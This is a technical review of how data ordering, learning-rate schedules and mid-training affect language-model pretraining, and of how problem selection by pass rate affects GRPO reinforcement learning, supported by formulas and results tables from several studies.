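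Researchers have tested curricula on much less text in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly the number a child encounters by early adolescence. Many teams tried curricula in the first round, in 2023. The organisers reported that these attempts were largely unsuccessful, although a few brought modest improvements. Changing the design of the model helped more. But teams could go through their text many times, so these results are weak evidence about single-pass training.

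### How learning-rate decay cancels the benefit

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, showed that a data order can work well with one learning-rate schedule and fail with another. They sorted documents by quality, not difficulty, and put the best last. A small classifier rated each document's similarity to instruction-following data and to popular answers on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A high-scoring document can be easy or hard for the model.

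They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, using three learning-rate schedules. One kept the rate constant after a short warm-up. Another, called *warmup-stable-decay*, kept it constant for most of training and lowered it over roughly the last 18 per cent. The third, cosine decay, lowered it gradually throughout. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks. Its second column is a rough calculation of the share of the learning rate, summed over all steps, that falls in the last tenth of training.

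| Schedule | Share of learning rate in the last tenth | Random order | Rising quality | Falling quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10% | 47.80 | 49.37 | 45.79 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 1.8% | 50.56 | 50.34 | – |
| Cosine decay | 0.2% | 49.13 | 49.73 | 47.63 |

Sorting documents from lowest to highest quality gained 1.6 points with a constant learning rate and 0.6 with cosine decay, but lost 0.2 with warmup-stable-decay. This is probably because the best documents hardly change the model if they arrive when the learning rate is almost zero.

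The benchmark scores don't fit this explanation exactly, since sorting helped more with cosine decay than with warmup-stable-decay. Held-out loss fits it better, because the advantage of sorting shrank steadily when Luo and colleagues lengthened the decay or lowered the final learning rate. But their held-out set consisted of the documents with the highest quality scores, so it favoured models that had just trained on similar documents.

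The 1.6-point gain from sorting is also less impressive because it was measured with a constant learning rate, the weakest schedule. Random order with a warmup-stable-decay schedule scored more than a point higher than that sorted run.

Zhang and colleagues describe their learning rate as fixed, although Luo and colleagues list them among the studies that used cosine decay. Sorting worked best for Luo and colleagues when the rate was fixed. The rate Zhang and colleagues used was also low. When Luo and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model in random order, raising the peak rate from 0.0001 to 0.003 improved the average score from 38.8 to 45.1. Changing the order made a difference of less than half a point at either rate. Ordinary training might therefore have done much better in Zhang and colleagues' experiments if the learning rate had been higher and had decayed at the end.

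### Two remedies

Luo and colleagues found two ways to keep the benefit of sorting. The simpler one is to lower the learning rate only to about a third of its peak. If the decay covers the last 18 per cent of training, the last tenth of the data then gets about 4.8 per cent of the total learning rate instead of 1.8 per cent.

The other option is to keep the learning rate constant and average the parameters of the last six checkpoints. Like learning-rate decay, averaging cancels much of the random movement between checkpoints. With sorted data, this gave a score of 50.95, compared with 49.94 for random order with the same averaging and 50.56 for random order with warmup-stable-decay.

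Combining sorting, moderate learning-rate decay and averaging improved the average score by 1.64 points over random order with the standard decay. Picking the best of a range of final learning rates probably exaggerates this gain slightly.

They also built a simple mathematical model to show why a long decay can be harmful. It assumes that each successive example points closer to the best solution. Suppose training lasts M steps, the learning rate decays over the last T_0 steps and the parameters start at distance L from the best solution. Ignoring constant factors, the final loss is

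(T_0 L/M)² + L²/T_0.

The first term is the loss from not following the improving data closely enough, and the second is the remaining noise. If training lasts a million steps and the decay covers the last tenth, the first term is 0.01L² and the second is negligible. Decaying over the last 10,000 steps makes each term 0.0001L², so the total is about 50 times smaller. In this model, the best decay takes up a smaller share of training as training gets longer.

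### Mid-training

Large developers mostly order whole sources of text, not individual documents. They first train on a broad collection of web pages, then, in a late phase called *mid-training*, move to a smaller and better collection with more mathematics, code, textbooks or other specialised text. The OLMo 2 and Phi-4 language models were both trained this way, and Llama 3's developers also changed their data mixture during pretraining.

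Mid-training orders data, but not necessarily from easy to hard. A textbook may be easier to predict than an average web page, and a mathematical proof may be harder. Developers put textbooks and proofs late in training because the model retains recent material better and because they don't have enough of this text to use throughout.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the video platform Bilibili tested the interaction between mid-training and the learning rate. The company compared cosine decay with warmup-stable-decay, each with and without extra books, papers and other curated text in the last 10 per cent of training. Warmup-stable-decay with the curated text gave the best average score, but adding the curated text under cosine decay slightly lowered the score. Li and colleagues suspect that the model needs time to adjust to new data, and that cosine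 decay had left the learning rate too low by then.

What a model sees late in training can matter much more than the exact order of its data. Li and colleagues trained two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, one on natural text and the other on natural text with 7 per cent instruction data, which resembles questions with answers. The second copy scored 51.2 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, compared with 43.8 for the first. This difference is far larger than the gains from sorting, but the late phase changed the total amount of curated text as well as its position. The instruction data may also have taught the model to handle exam questions as much as it taught new knowledge.

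Luo and colleagues tested document order in such a pipeline, training on 29 billion tokens of ordinary web text and then 5 billion of better text. Sorting both phases by quality, with a constant learning rate and averaging, raised the average score by 1.2 points over random order with standard learning-rate decay. Sorting only the second phase did not improve the score. They suggest that sorting the first phase may help the model forget the worst documents.

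### Choosing the data and learning-rate schedules together

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (October 2026) compares placing specialised text at the very end of training with mixing it into ordinary text earlier. Its main model, with 630 million parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10, 25 or about 48 per cent were mathematics. Within each comparison, the total amount of each kind of text stayed the same and only its timing changed.

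For example, if mathematics makes up 10 per cent of the second phase, it can fill all of the last tenth, half of the last fifth or a fifth of the last half. The table shows what share of the second phase's total learning rate the mathematics receives in each case, assuming a decaying rate falls linearly to zero.

| Share of mathematics once it enters | Point of entry | Share of learning rate, constant | Share of learning rate, decaying |
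|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% of the way through | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 80% of the way through | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | halfway | 10% | 5% |

Mixing the mathematics in earlier gave a lower loss on mathematics than saving it for the end when the learning rate decayed throughout the phase, but saving it for the end was best when the learning rate was constant. The same reversal occurred in a larger, 3-billion-parameter model with a different design. The study covered more than 250 training runs.

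The paper explains the reversal with a mathematical model. With a constant learning rate, the mathematics data has the same total influence wherever it comes in training, so it works best at the end, where it can correct errors that built up earlier. With a decaying rate, moving some of the data earlier increases its influence, which can outweigh the advantage of putting it last.

Results were best when the learning rate stayed high as the mathematics entered and fell only near the end. This held in all 19 sets of runs that varied the length of the decay. For the 630-million-parameter model, when the share of mathematics jumped to its final level, the best decay covered the last 40 per cent of the period with mathematics. If mathematics fills the last tenth of the phase, that decay would cover only the last 4 per cent of the phase.

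Batch size offers another way to solve the problem. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, modelled the error after training for time t as approximately

t^(−s) + η ∫ K(t − τ) σ²(τ)/b(τ) dτ.

The first term is what the model has not yet learnt, and s depends on the task. The second is accumulated noise, where σ² is the noise in the data at time τ, b is the batch size and K gives more weight to recent noise. If the good data are a quarter as noisy as the rest, cutting the batch size to a quarter keeps the noise level the same and allows four times as many training steps.

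The theory implies that the timing of the good data doesn't matter when noise is the main obstacle and the batch size adapts in this way, but that the good data should come late when the model is limited mainly by the number of steps. Zhu and colleagues therefore reduced the batch size at the start of mid-training, kept it low for a while and then raised it. On a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 108 billion tokens, this schedule beat warmup-stable-decay by 1.7 points on average and cosine decay by 3.0. The gain came from adjusting the training schedule to the better data, not from sorting the documents by difficulty.

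### Testing the finished model on its own training data

The end of training is not always the best place for the most valuable text. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) looked for a better place by measuring the finished model's loss on each training batch and plotting it against when the model had trained on that batch. The model retained more from the periods where this curve is low.

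The batches came from the same mixture of text in random order, so differences in difficulty averaged out. The finished model did about as well on early batches as on text it had never seen. It did best on batches from later in training, but often not on the very last ones.

To test whether the curve could guide data order, the team trained a 610-million-parameter model on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a mixture with much more code. They ran the experiment ten times, putting the code-rich text in a different tenth of training each time. With all three learning-rate schedules they tried, held-out loss on code was lowest when the code-rich text came where the curve was lowest. This placement also worked better than spreading the text evenly through training.

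In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1 per cent of its peak after 70 per cent of the steps. The best data helped most when it was introduced just before then, even though the ordinary training loss fell quickly after the drop.

Much of the curve's shape comes from AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. At each step, AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly, which gradually erases old updates. If η_i is the learning rate at step i and λ is the strength of the shrinking, the weight of update i in the final model is

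c_i = η_i λ (1 − η_{i+1}λ)(1 − η_{i+2}λ) … (1 − η_T λ),

where T is the last step. With a constant ηλ of 0.001, an update made 1,000 steps before the end keeps about 37 per cent of its original weight, and one made 5,000 steps before the end keeps less than 1 per cent. If the learning rate also decays, the last updates start with very little weight. The greatest weight then falls somewhere before the end.

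Bergsma and colleagues combined these weights with a correction for how far the model had progressed when it saw each batch. After fitting the correction on models with 111 million parameters, they accurately predicted the curve's shape for models with up to 3.3 billion. A developer can therefore estimate the best position without training the large model twice.

The method may also explain a result from Llama 3. Its developers reported that adding school-level maths problems at the end of training greatly helped the 8-billion-parameter model on similar problems but did not help the 405-billion-parameter model. According to Bergsma and colleagues, the larger model's final phase lasted only about three training steps, with a learning rate close to zero, so it could hardly have learnt anything from the new data.

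Finally, they continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model on 18 billion tokens, including a block of 1.3 billion tokens with extra mathematics. The block helped more when it came in the middle of this phase than at the end, at each of three learning rates. The differences were small, as expected for such a small share of the model's total training.

### Do any of these gains come from avoiding redundancy?

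Sorting a fixed set of documents cannot by itself avoid redundancy, because the model still trains on every document once. Sorting can save computation only if the model reaches its target early and training stops there. With an easy-to-hard order, stopping early leaves out the hardest documents, which the model is least likely to have mastered.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of order in three curricula that peaked early. They took the text each model had seen before its best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained a new model on it. The new models did better than one trained on the full range of text in random order, so part of the gain came from leaving out the hardest text, probably because this removed noise rather than redundancy. The original curricula did better still, so the order also helped.

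Sorting may even make redundancy worse in the short term, because it puts similar documents next to each other. Elgaar and Amiri's frequency order, for example, placed much of the code early. A model that has just read thousands of similar files probably learns less from the next one than from a different kind of text. This could be one reason why, in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the interleaved version, which returned to easy text ten times, worked best for the compression ratio.

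The gains from quality sorting and mid-training come instead from giving more weight to text that resembles the tasks the developer wants the model to do well. None of the schedules depends on whether the model has already learnt a document.

Developers remove much of the obvious redundancy before training starts. Zhang and colleagues used a collection whose creators had removed near-duplicates. While cleaning the data for their model, Li and colleagues found that one drop-down menu listing the months appeared 156,000 times in a large collection of web pages.

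A direct test would train a model on a sorted collection, skip documents that the model already predicts about as well as it ever will, and use the saved compute to train on new ones. It would compare the result with the same curriculum without skipping and with random order, with equal compute for all three. None of these pretraining studies made that comparison.

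## What do solved problems contribute in reinforcement learning of language models?

A problem that a language model solves every time contributes nothing to the most common form of reinforcement learning, but generating the attempts still takes computation. Problems that the model never solves also contribute nothing, and early in training they can be more common than those it always solves. Several studies have raised accuracy by one to five points by favouring problems that the model solves about half the time, but a comparison that repeated each method 12 times found no reliable gain. Fixed easy-to-hard orders have not consistently beaten random order either.

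### Scoring each attempt against its group

This kind of training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known answer or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, called rollouts, without a solution to copy. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

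A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. As Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, writes it, an attempt with reward r_i has the *advantage*

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s,

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. The advantage sets how hard the training step pushes the model towards the attempt, or away from it if the advantage is negative.

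If seven of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.35 and the wrong one has an advantage of −2.47. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Such a group doesn't change the model, except through an optional penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. In supervised training, mastered examples still produce a small gradient.

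### How often a group gives no signal

Suppose the model makes k attempts at a problem and each one succeeds independently with probability p, the pass rate. The chance that all of them succeed is p^k, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k. Both cannot happen at once, so the chance of a zero-signal group is

p^k + (1 − p)^k.

With eight attempts, this is 66 per cent at a pass rate of 0.95 and under 1 per cent at 0.5. The last column of the table gives the average total size of the advantages in a group of eight, relative to the total for a problem with a pass rate of 0.5.

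| Pass rate | No signal, 4 attempts | No signal, 8 attempts | No signal, 16 attempts | Average total advantage, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 17% | 3% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 45% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 66% | 44% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 6% |

The formula is symmetric, so a pass rate of 0.05 gives the same figures as 0.95.

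Koyluoglu measured the pass rates of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 37,970 competition-style maths problems. Before training, the model solved 17.1 per cent of them in all eight attempts and 34.3 per cent in none. Solved problems therefore accounted for only a third of the groups of attempts that gave no training signal. Their share grows as the model improves. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the proportion of problems with only correct attempts kept rising during training.

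Making more attempts at each problem reduces the share of zero-signal groups only slowly. When Koyluoglu chose problems at random, the share during training was 62 per cent with four attempts, 48 with eight, 37 with sixteen and 31 with thirty-two. Most of these groups came from problems the model almost always or almost never solved.

### Why the signal peaks near a pass rate of one half

If c of the k attempts are correct, each correct one is (k − c)/k above the average and each wrong one is c/k below it. These distances add up to 2c(k − c)/k. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the total size of the advantages:

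Σ|A_i| = 2√((k − 1) c (k − c) / k).

The sum of the absolute normalised advantages across a problem's attempts is largest when half the attempts are correct. With eight attempts, the sum is 7.5 for four correct answers, 4.9 for seven and zero for eight.

*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, without the optional penalty, the gradient from a group can be no larger than a constant times the spread of its rewards. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CurES*, derive a limit on how much one update can improve the model's pass rate on a problem. If δ is the largest change they allow in the model's behaviour, the improvement is at most about

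√(2δ p(1 − p)).

At a pass rate of 0.95, the limit is 44 per cent of its value at 0.5, and it is zero when the model always or never succeeds. The model therefore cannot learn much directly from solved problems. But a problem with a pass rate of one half isn't always useful, because its gradient can be large without helping the model solve other problems.

### Paying before the result is known

In *Selective Rollout* (2026), generating the attempts took about 95 per cent of the running time. A group with no signal can be identified only after the model has finished, or nearly finished, generating it. Most of the computation has been done by then, so skipping the update saves little. In supervised training, by contrast, skipping the backward pass saves about two thirds of the computation for an example.

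Zero-signal groups, like mastered examples in supervised training, shrink a training step that averages over the whole batch. When half the groups have no signal, the step is also noisier because it comes from half as many problems.

### Resampling until the groups are mixed

Yu and colleagues discard the zero-signal groups and keep generating new ones until the batch is full of mixed groups. They call this *dynamic sampling*. If a share z of the groups has no signal, filling the batch takes 1/(1 − z) times as many groups on average, or twice as many when z is one half.

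The test of dynamic sampling used Qwen2.5-32B and the 2024 AIME, a hard maths competition for American school students. Plain GRPO scored 30 per cent, four other changes raised this to 42, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50. The eight-point gain is a rough estimate because the exam has only 30 problems and dynamic sampling was the last of several changes to a single system.

Yu and colleagues reported that the extra attempts hardly affected training time. Every machine in their system waits for the longest answers to finish, so the extra attempts can apparently use capacity that would otherwise be idle, though they still increase the total computation. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared methods after they had generated the same number of tokens and found that dynamic sampling did worse than ordinary GRPO.

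### Filtering by measured pass rate

Koyluoglu describes a filter called POLARIS that removes solved problems. Before training, it removes every problem that the model solves in all eight attempts. At the end of each training stage, it also removes problems on which the model's accuracy is above 0.9. It does not remove problems that the model never solves.

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a problem's pass rate. By the formula above, a filter that requires both correct and wrong answers removes 17 per cent of the problems with a pass rate of 0.8, which are still useful, and 43 per cent of those with a pass rate of 0.1.

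The measurements take a lot of computation. Eight attempts at each of Koyluoglu's problems come to 303,760 attempts, 19 times as many as one of the shorter training runs used. The measurements also go out of date as the model learns. According to *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026), filters that are updated in stages to match the model's current ability run full attempts over the training set at every stage.

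Ready-made difficulty labels need no such attempts, but they are poor substitutes because a fixed label can't reflect which problems a particular model has mastered. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* reports no gain from filtering only by the difficulty levels that come with a maths dataset. The difficulty labels on Koyluoglu's problems were based on a stronger model and identified only about a third of the zero-signal problems for Qwen3-1.7B.

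### Predicting the pass rate beforehand

Predicting which problems will give mixed groups avoids generating attempts at the others. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* describes a small test of this. At each step, a learned predictor estimated the pass rates of 24 candidate problems, and training used the eight closest to one half. This needed one forward pass over the candidates and no extra attempts. The method improved two small models, while choosing eight of the 24 at random did no better than ordinary GRPO. A simple running estimate of each problem's pass rate gave most of the gain.

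*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) also uses a small model to predict pass rates. Compared with choosing prompts at random, this method reached the same results in 1.4 to 2 times fewer steps and raised final accuracy by 1.6 to 1.9 points on maths and 4.1 to 5.7 on logic. It performed about as well as dynamic sampling with up to 69 per cent fewer attempts and 28 to 47 per cent less training time. Training time fell less than the number of attempts, which fits Yu and colleagues' point about machines waiting for the longest answers.

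Koyluoglu's method sorts the problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. For each bin, it estimates how much the rewards currently vary and tracks the uncertainty of that estimate. To choose a problem, it randomly draws a plausible value for each bin and takes a problem from the bin with the highest value. The uncertainty of an unused bin slowly grows, so the method eventually tries that bin again. It can therefore detect when problems that were once too hard start to give mixed groups, or when the model has forgotten problems it used to solve.

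The table compares five ways of choosing training problems for Qwen3-1.7B. Each run had 250 steps, with eight problems per step and eight attempts at each problem. Accuracy is measured on 500 held-out problems, and the untrained model answered 37.5 per cent of them correctly.

| Method | Accuracy | Zero-signal groups used in training | Attempts generated in training | Measured all pass rates first |
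|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 40.2% | 46% | 16,000 | no |
| Filter: keep problems solved 1 to 7 times in 8 | 41.2% | 18% | 16,000 | yes |
| Fixed weights favouring hard but solvable problems | 41.6% | 19% | 16,000 | yes |
| Koyluoglu's adaptive bins | 42.3% | 11% | 16,000 | yes |
| Dynamic sampling | 42.5% | 0% | 34,280 | no |

The adaptive bins matched dynamic sampling with fewer than half the attempts, not counting the 303,760 used to build the bins. Dynamic sampling generated 18,280 extra attempts, so measuring the whole pool reduces the total number of attempts only if about 17 or more runs share the measurements. Koyluoglu suggests that fewer attempts per problem might be enough to sort them into bins.

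Random choice also did badly in this set-up. It did better with four problems per step and sixteen attempts at each, reaching 41.6 per cent from the same 16,000 attempts. This reduces the advantage of the adaptive bins from 2.0 points to 0.6, which is within the variation between runs. With twice as many attempts, the best result was 42.9 per cent for the bins and still 41.6 for random choice.

### Choosing problems and attempts together

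Zeng and colleagues use their formula to decide both which problems to train on and how many attempts to make at each. Zeng and colleagues presented the method, CurES, at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It divides the data into 15 parts and starts each part with four trial attempts at every problem. It then chooses problem x with a probability proportional to

exp(√(p(1 − p)) / τ),

where p is the estimated pass rate and τ controls how strongly the choice favours intermediate problems. With τ = 0.2, for instance, a problem with a pass rate of 0.5 is 12 times as likely to come up as one that the model always solves. Solved problems become rare but never disappear.

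New attempts update the estimates. If a problem had three correct answers in the four trial attempts and then seven in eight training attempts, its estimated pass rate rises from 3/4 to 10/12. CurES also makes more attempts at problems whose gradients vary most from one attempt to the next, mostly those of intermediate difficulty.

After the same number of training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 44.9 on eight maths benchmarks with CurES, 42.8 with DAPO and 41.6 with GRPO. It averaged 44.0 with MoPPS, which predicts pass rates without the trial attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.4 with CurES and 47.6 with GRPO. CurES did not improve results with every training algorithm. With REINFORCE++, an alternative to GRPO, the larger model averaged 49.6 with CurES and 50.2 without it.

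Both parts of the method helped. The smaller model scored 43.7 without the adjusted number of attempts and 44.1 without the adjusted choice of problems. Choosing problems by pass rate therefore explains only part of the gain over GRPO.

CurES reached GRPO's best score on one benchmark in 4.5 hours instead of 20.1 for the smaller model, and in 10.8 instead of 41.8 for the larger one. If these times leave out the trial attempts, the real saving is smaller. Training on each part takes ten steps of 8,192 attempts. If a part held about 20,000 problems, four trial attempts per problem would roughly double the number of attempts.

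### A test with 12 repetitions

In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains hold when everything else in training stays the same. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths, logic and science problems, running each method with 12 random seeds. Ordinary GRPO raised the average score from 42.0 to 49.8. None of eight methods that selected or reweighted the attempts differed reliably from ordinary GRPO.

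One of the eight, a pass-rate filter, changed the score by 0.08 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.67 to 0.82), so a gain of several points is unlikely in this setting. But the filter kept a group only if two or three of its five attempts were correct. Even at a pass rate of 0.5, that discards 37.5 per cent of groups, many of them useful. The filter also ran after generation and did not replace the discarded groups. The result is evidence against simply deleting uninformative groups, but it doesn't test dynamic sampling or prediction.

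Liang and colleagues also tried three methods that changed the mixture of maths, logic and science during training, including a learning-progress curriculum. The methods' average gains over a fixed equal mixture were between 0.2 and 0.6 points, too small to rule out chance. The selection method that scored highest after three seeds fell below ordinary GRPO after 12.

Koyluoglu's results also suggest that removing zero-signal groups is not enough by itself. Across ten combinations of problems per step and attempts per problem, the share of these groups that the adaptive bins removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. The gain was larger when each step covered a wider range of difficulty, but deliberately widening the range helped much less than this pattern would imply.

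### Fixed easy-to-hard orders

A fixed easy-to-hard order handles solved problems poorly because it starts with the problems the model is most likely to get right on every attempt. But by the time training reaches the hard problems, the model may have learnt enough to solve some of them.

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (March 2026) tested such orders on artificial problems whose difficulty the researchers could set exactly. Some were arithmetic word problems, with harder ones needing more steps or more numbers. Others were puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The paper compared random order with staged and cumulative curricula, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy, for models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters.

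Random and easy-to-hard order gave nearly the same results after reinforcement learning. For one type of arithmetic problem, the models trained on levels 1 to 5 and were tested on levels up to 18. On the hardest, level 11 and above, Llama3.2-1B improved from 3 per cent to 27 with random order and 28 with easy-to-hard, and Qwen3-1.7B from 69 per cent to 75 and 76 respectively. Order had no consistent effect in supervised fine-tuning on written solutions either, and this fine-tuning sometimes made models worse at hard problems.

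The study gave all methods the same number of updates and compared final accuracy, so it could have missed a curriculum that only helped the model learn faster at first. It also did not test curricula that adjust to the model's results.

The positive results for easy-to-hard order are narrower. Inamdar and colleagues found that it helped in short runs on problems just above a model's level, which excludes problems the model has already mastered. Some adaptive methods also move from easy to hard without a fixed schedule. One of them, AdaRFT, changes its target difficulty according to the model's rewards (*Prompts Live on an Arc*, 2026).

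### How training at one difficulty affects the others

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, offer an explanation for why the best order varies. Their August 2026 study mostly used supervised fine-tuning, so it bears on reinforcement learning only indirectly. If g_i is the average gradient at difficulty level i, they define the *relative transfer* from level j to level i as

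Re(i, j) = (g_i · g_j) / (g_i · g_i).

The relative transfer from level j to level i is how much a small step on level j lowers the loss on level i, divided by how much a step on level i itself would lower it. If the gradient is (1, 0) for easy problems and (0.8, 0.6) for hard ones, the relative transfer from hard to easy is 0.8. Training on the hard problems then improves the easy ones 80 per cent as much as training on the easy ones would, so there is little reason to repeat the easy ones. If the hard gradient were (0.1, 1), the figure would be only 10 per cent.

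Ding and Ye trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Sudoku puzzles, artificial maths problems and programming tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the "half random" version, half the examples at each stage of the curriculum came from all levels.

| Task | Easy to hard | Half random | Random order | Adjusted by transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5 | 19.0 | 16.4 | 23.1 |
| Maths | 35.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 42.8 |
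| Programming | 58.0 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 61.9 |

Transfer from the hardest level to the easier ones was strong for Sudoku and much weaker for the other tasks. This fits the results, because a staged curriculum stops training on easy problems and works only if later training maintains the model's ability to solve them. The last column shows a method that measures transfer every 25 steps and repeats the levels that benefit least from current training.

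The maths and programming tests had only 200 problems each, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The Sudoku test had 1,000 puzzles and is more reliable. Ding and Ye also fine-tuned a model on its own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning. In that experiment, easy-to-hard order scored 61.2 per cent on school maths problems and random order scored 60.1 per cent.

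### When the model still needs easy problems

Easy problems are essential when the model solves no hard ones, because no selection method can get a signal from a problem with a pass rate of zero. At a pass rate of 0.001, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures less than 1 per cent of the time. If practice on easier problems raises the pass rate on the hard problem to 0.05, this becomes 34 per cent. Easy problems can therefore help the model learn harder ones later, although they give no signal of their own once the model has solved them.

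The easy problems don't necessarily have to come first. On another type of arithmetic problem in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Llama3.2-1B initially solved 59 per cent of problems up to level 6 but only 4 per cent at level 10. Training on all levels up to 10 raised its level 10 score to 94 per cent, whether the problems came in random order or from easy to hard. A random mixture contains easy problems from the beginning, which may be enough.

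A teacher can also make a hard problem easier instead of replacing it. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) gives the model guidance from a teacher on problems it cannot solve, then tests it without that help. The guided methods improved faster at first, but after 1,200 steps all methods, including plain GRPO, had broadly similar results.

Selecting problems of intermediate difficulty does not replace this kind of help. In Koyluoglu's experiments, the adaptive bins mainly made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. It solved 15.1 per cent of held-out problems in all 16 attempts, compared with 14.2 per cent when problems were chosen at random. The share it solved at least once was no higher.

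Leaving out most of the solved problems did no visible harm. On the third of the held-out problems that were easiest for the untrained model, choosing training problems with adaptive bins led to a score 0.3 points higher than choosing them at random. Some rechecking is still worthwhile, because a problem's status can change. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20 per cent of all the questions gave no signal at first but began to give one during training.

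Zero-signal groups come mostly from all-or-nothing rewards. When Koyluoglu trained a financial research agent whose reports could earn partial credit, only 1.1 per cent of groups had identical rewards. Even so, the adaptive method came within half a point of the final score of random choice using 45 per cent of the attempts. However, each method was run only once, and further training brought no improvement.
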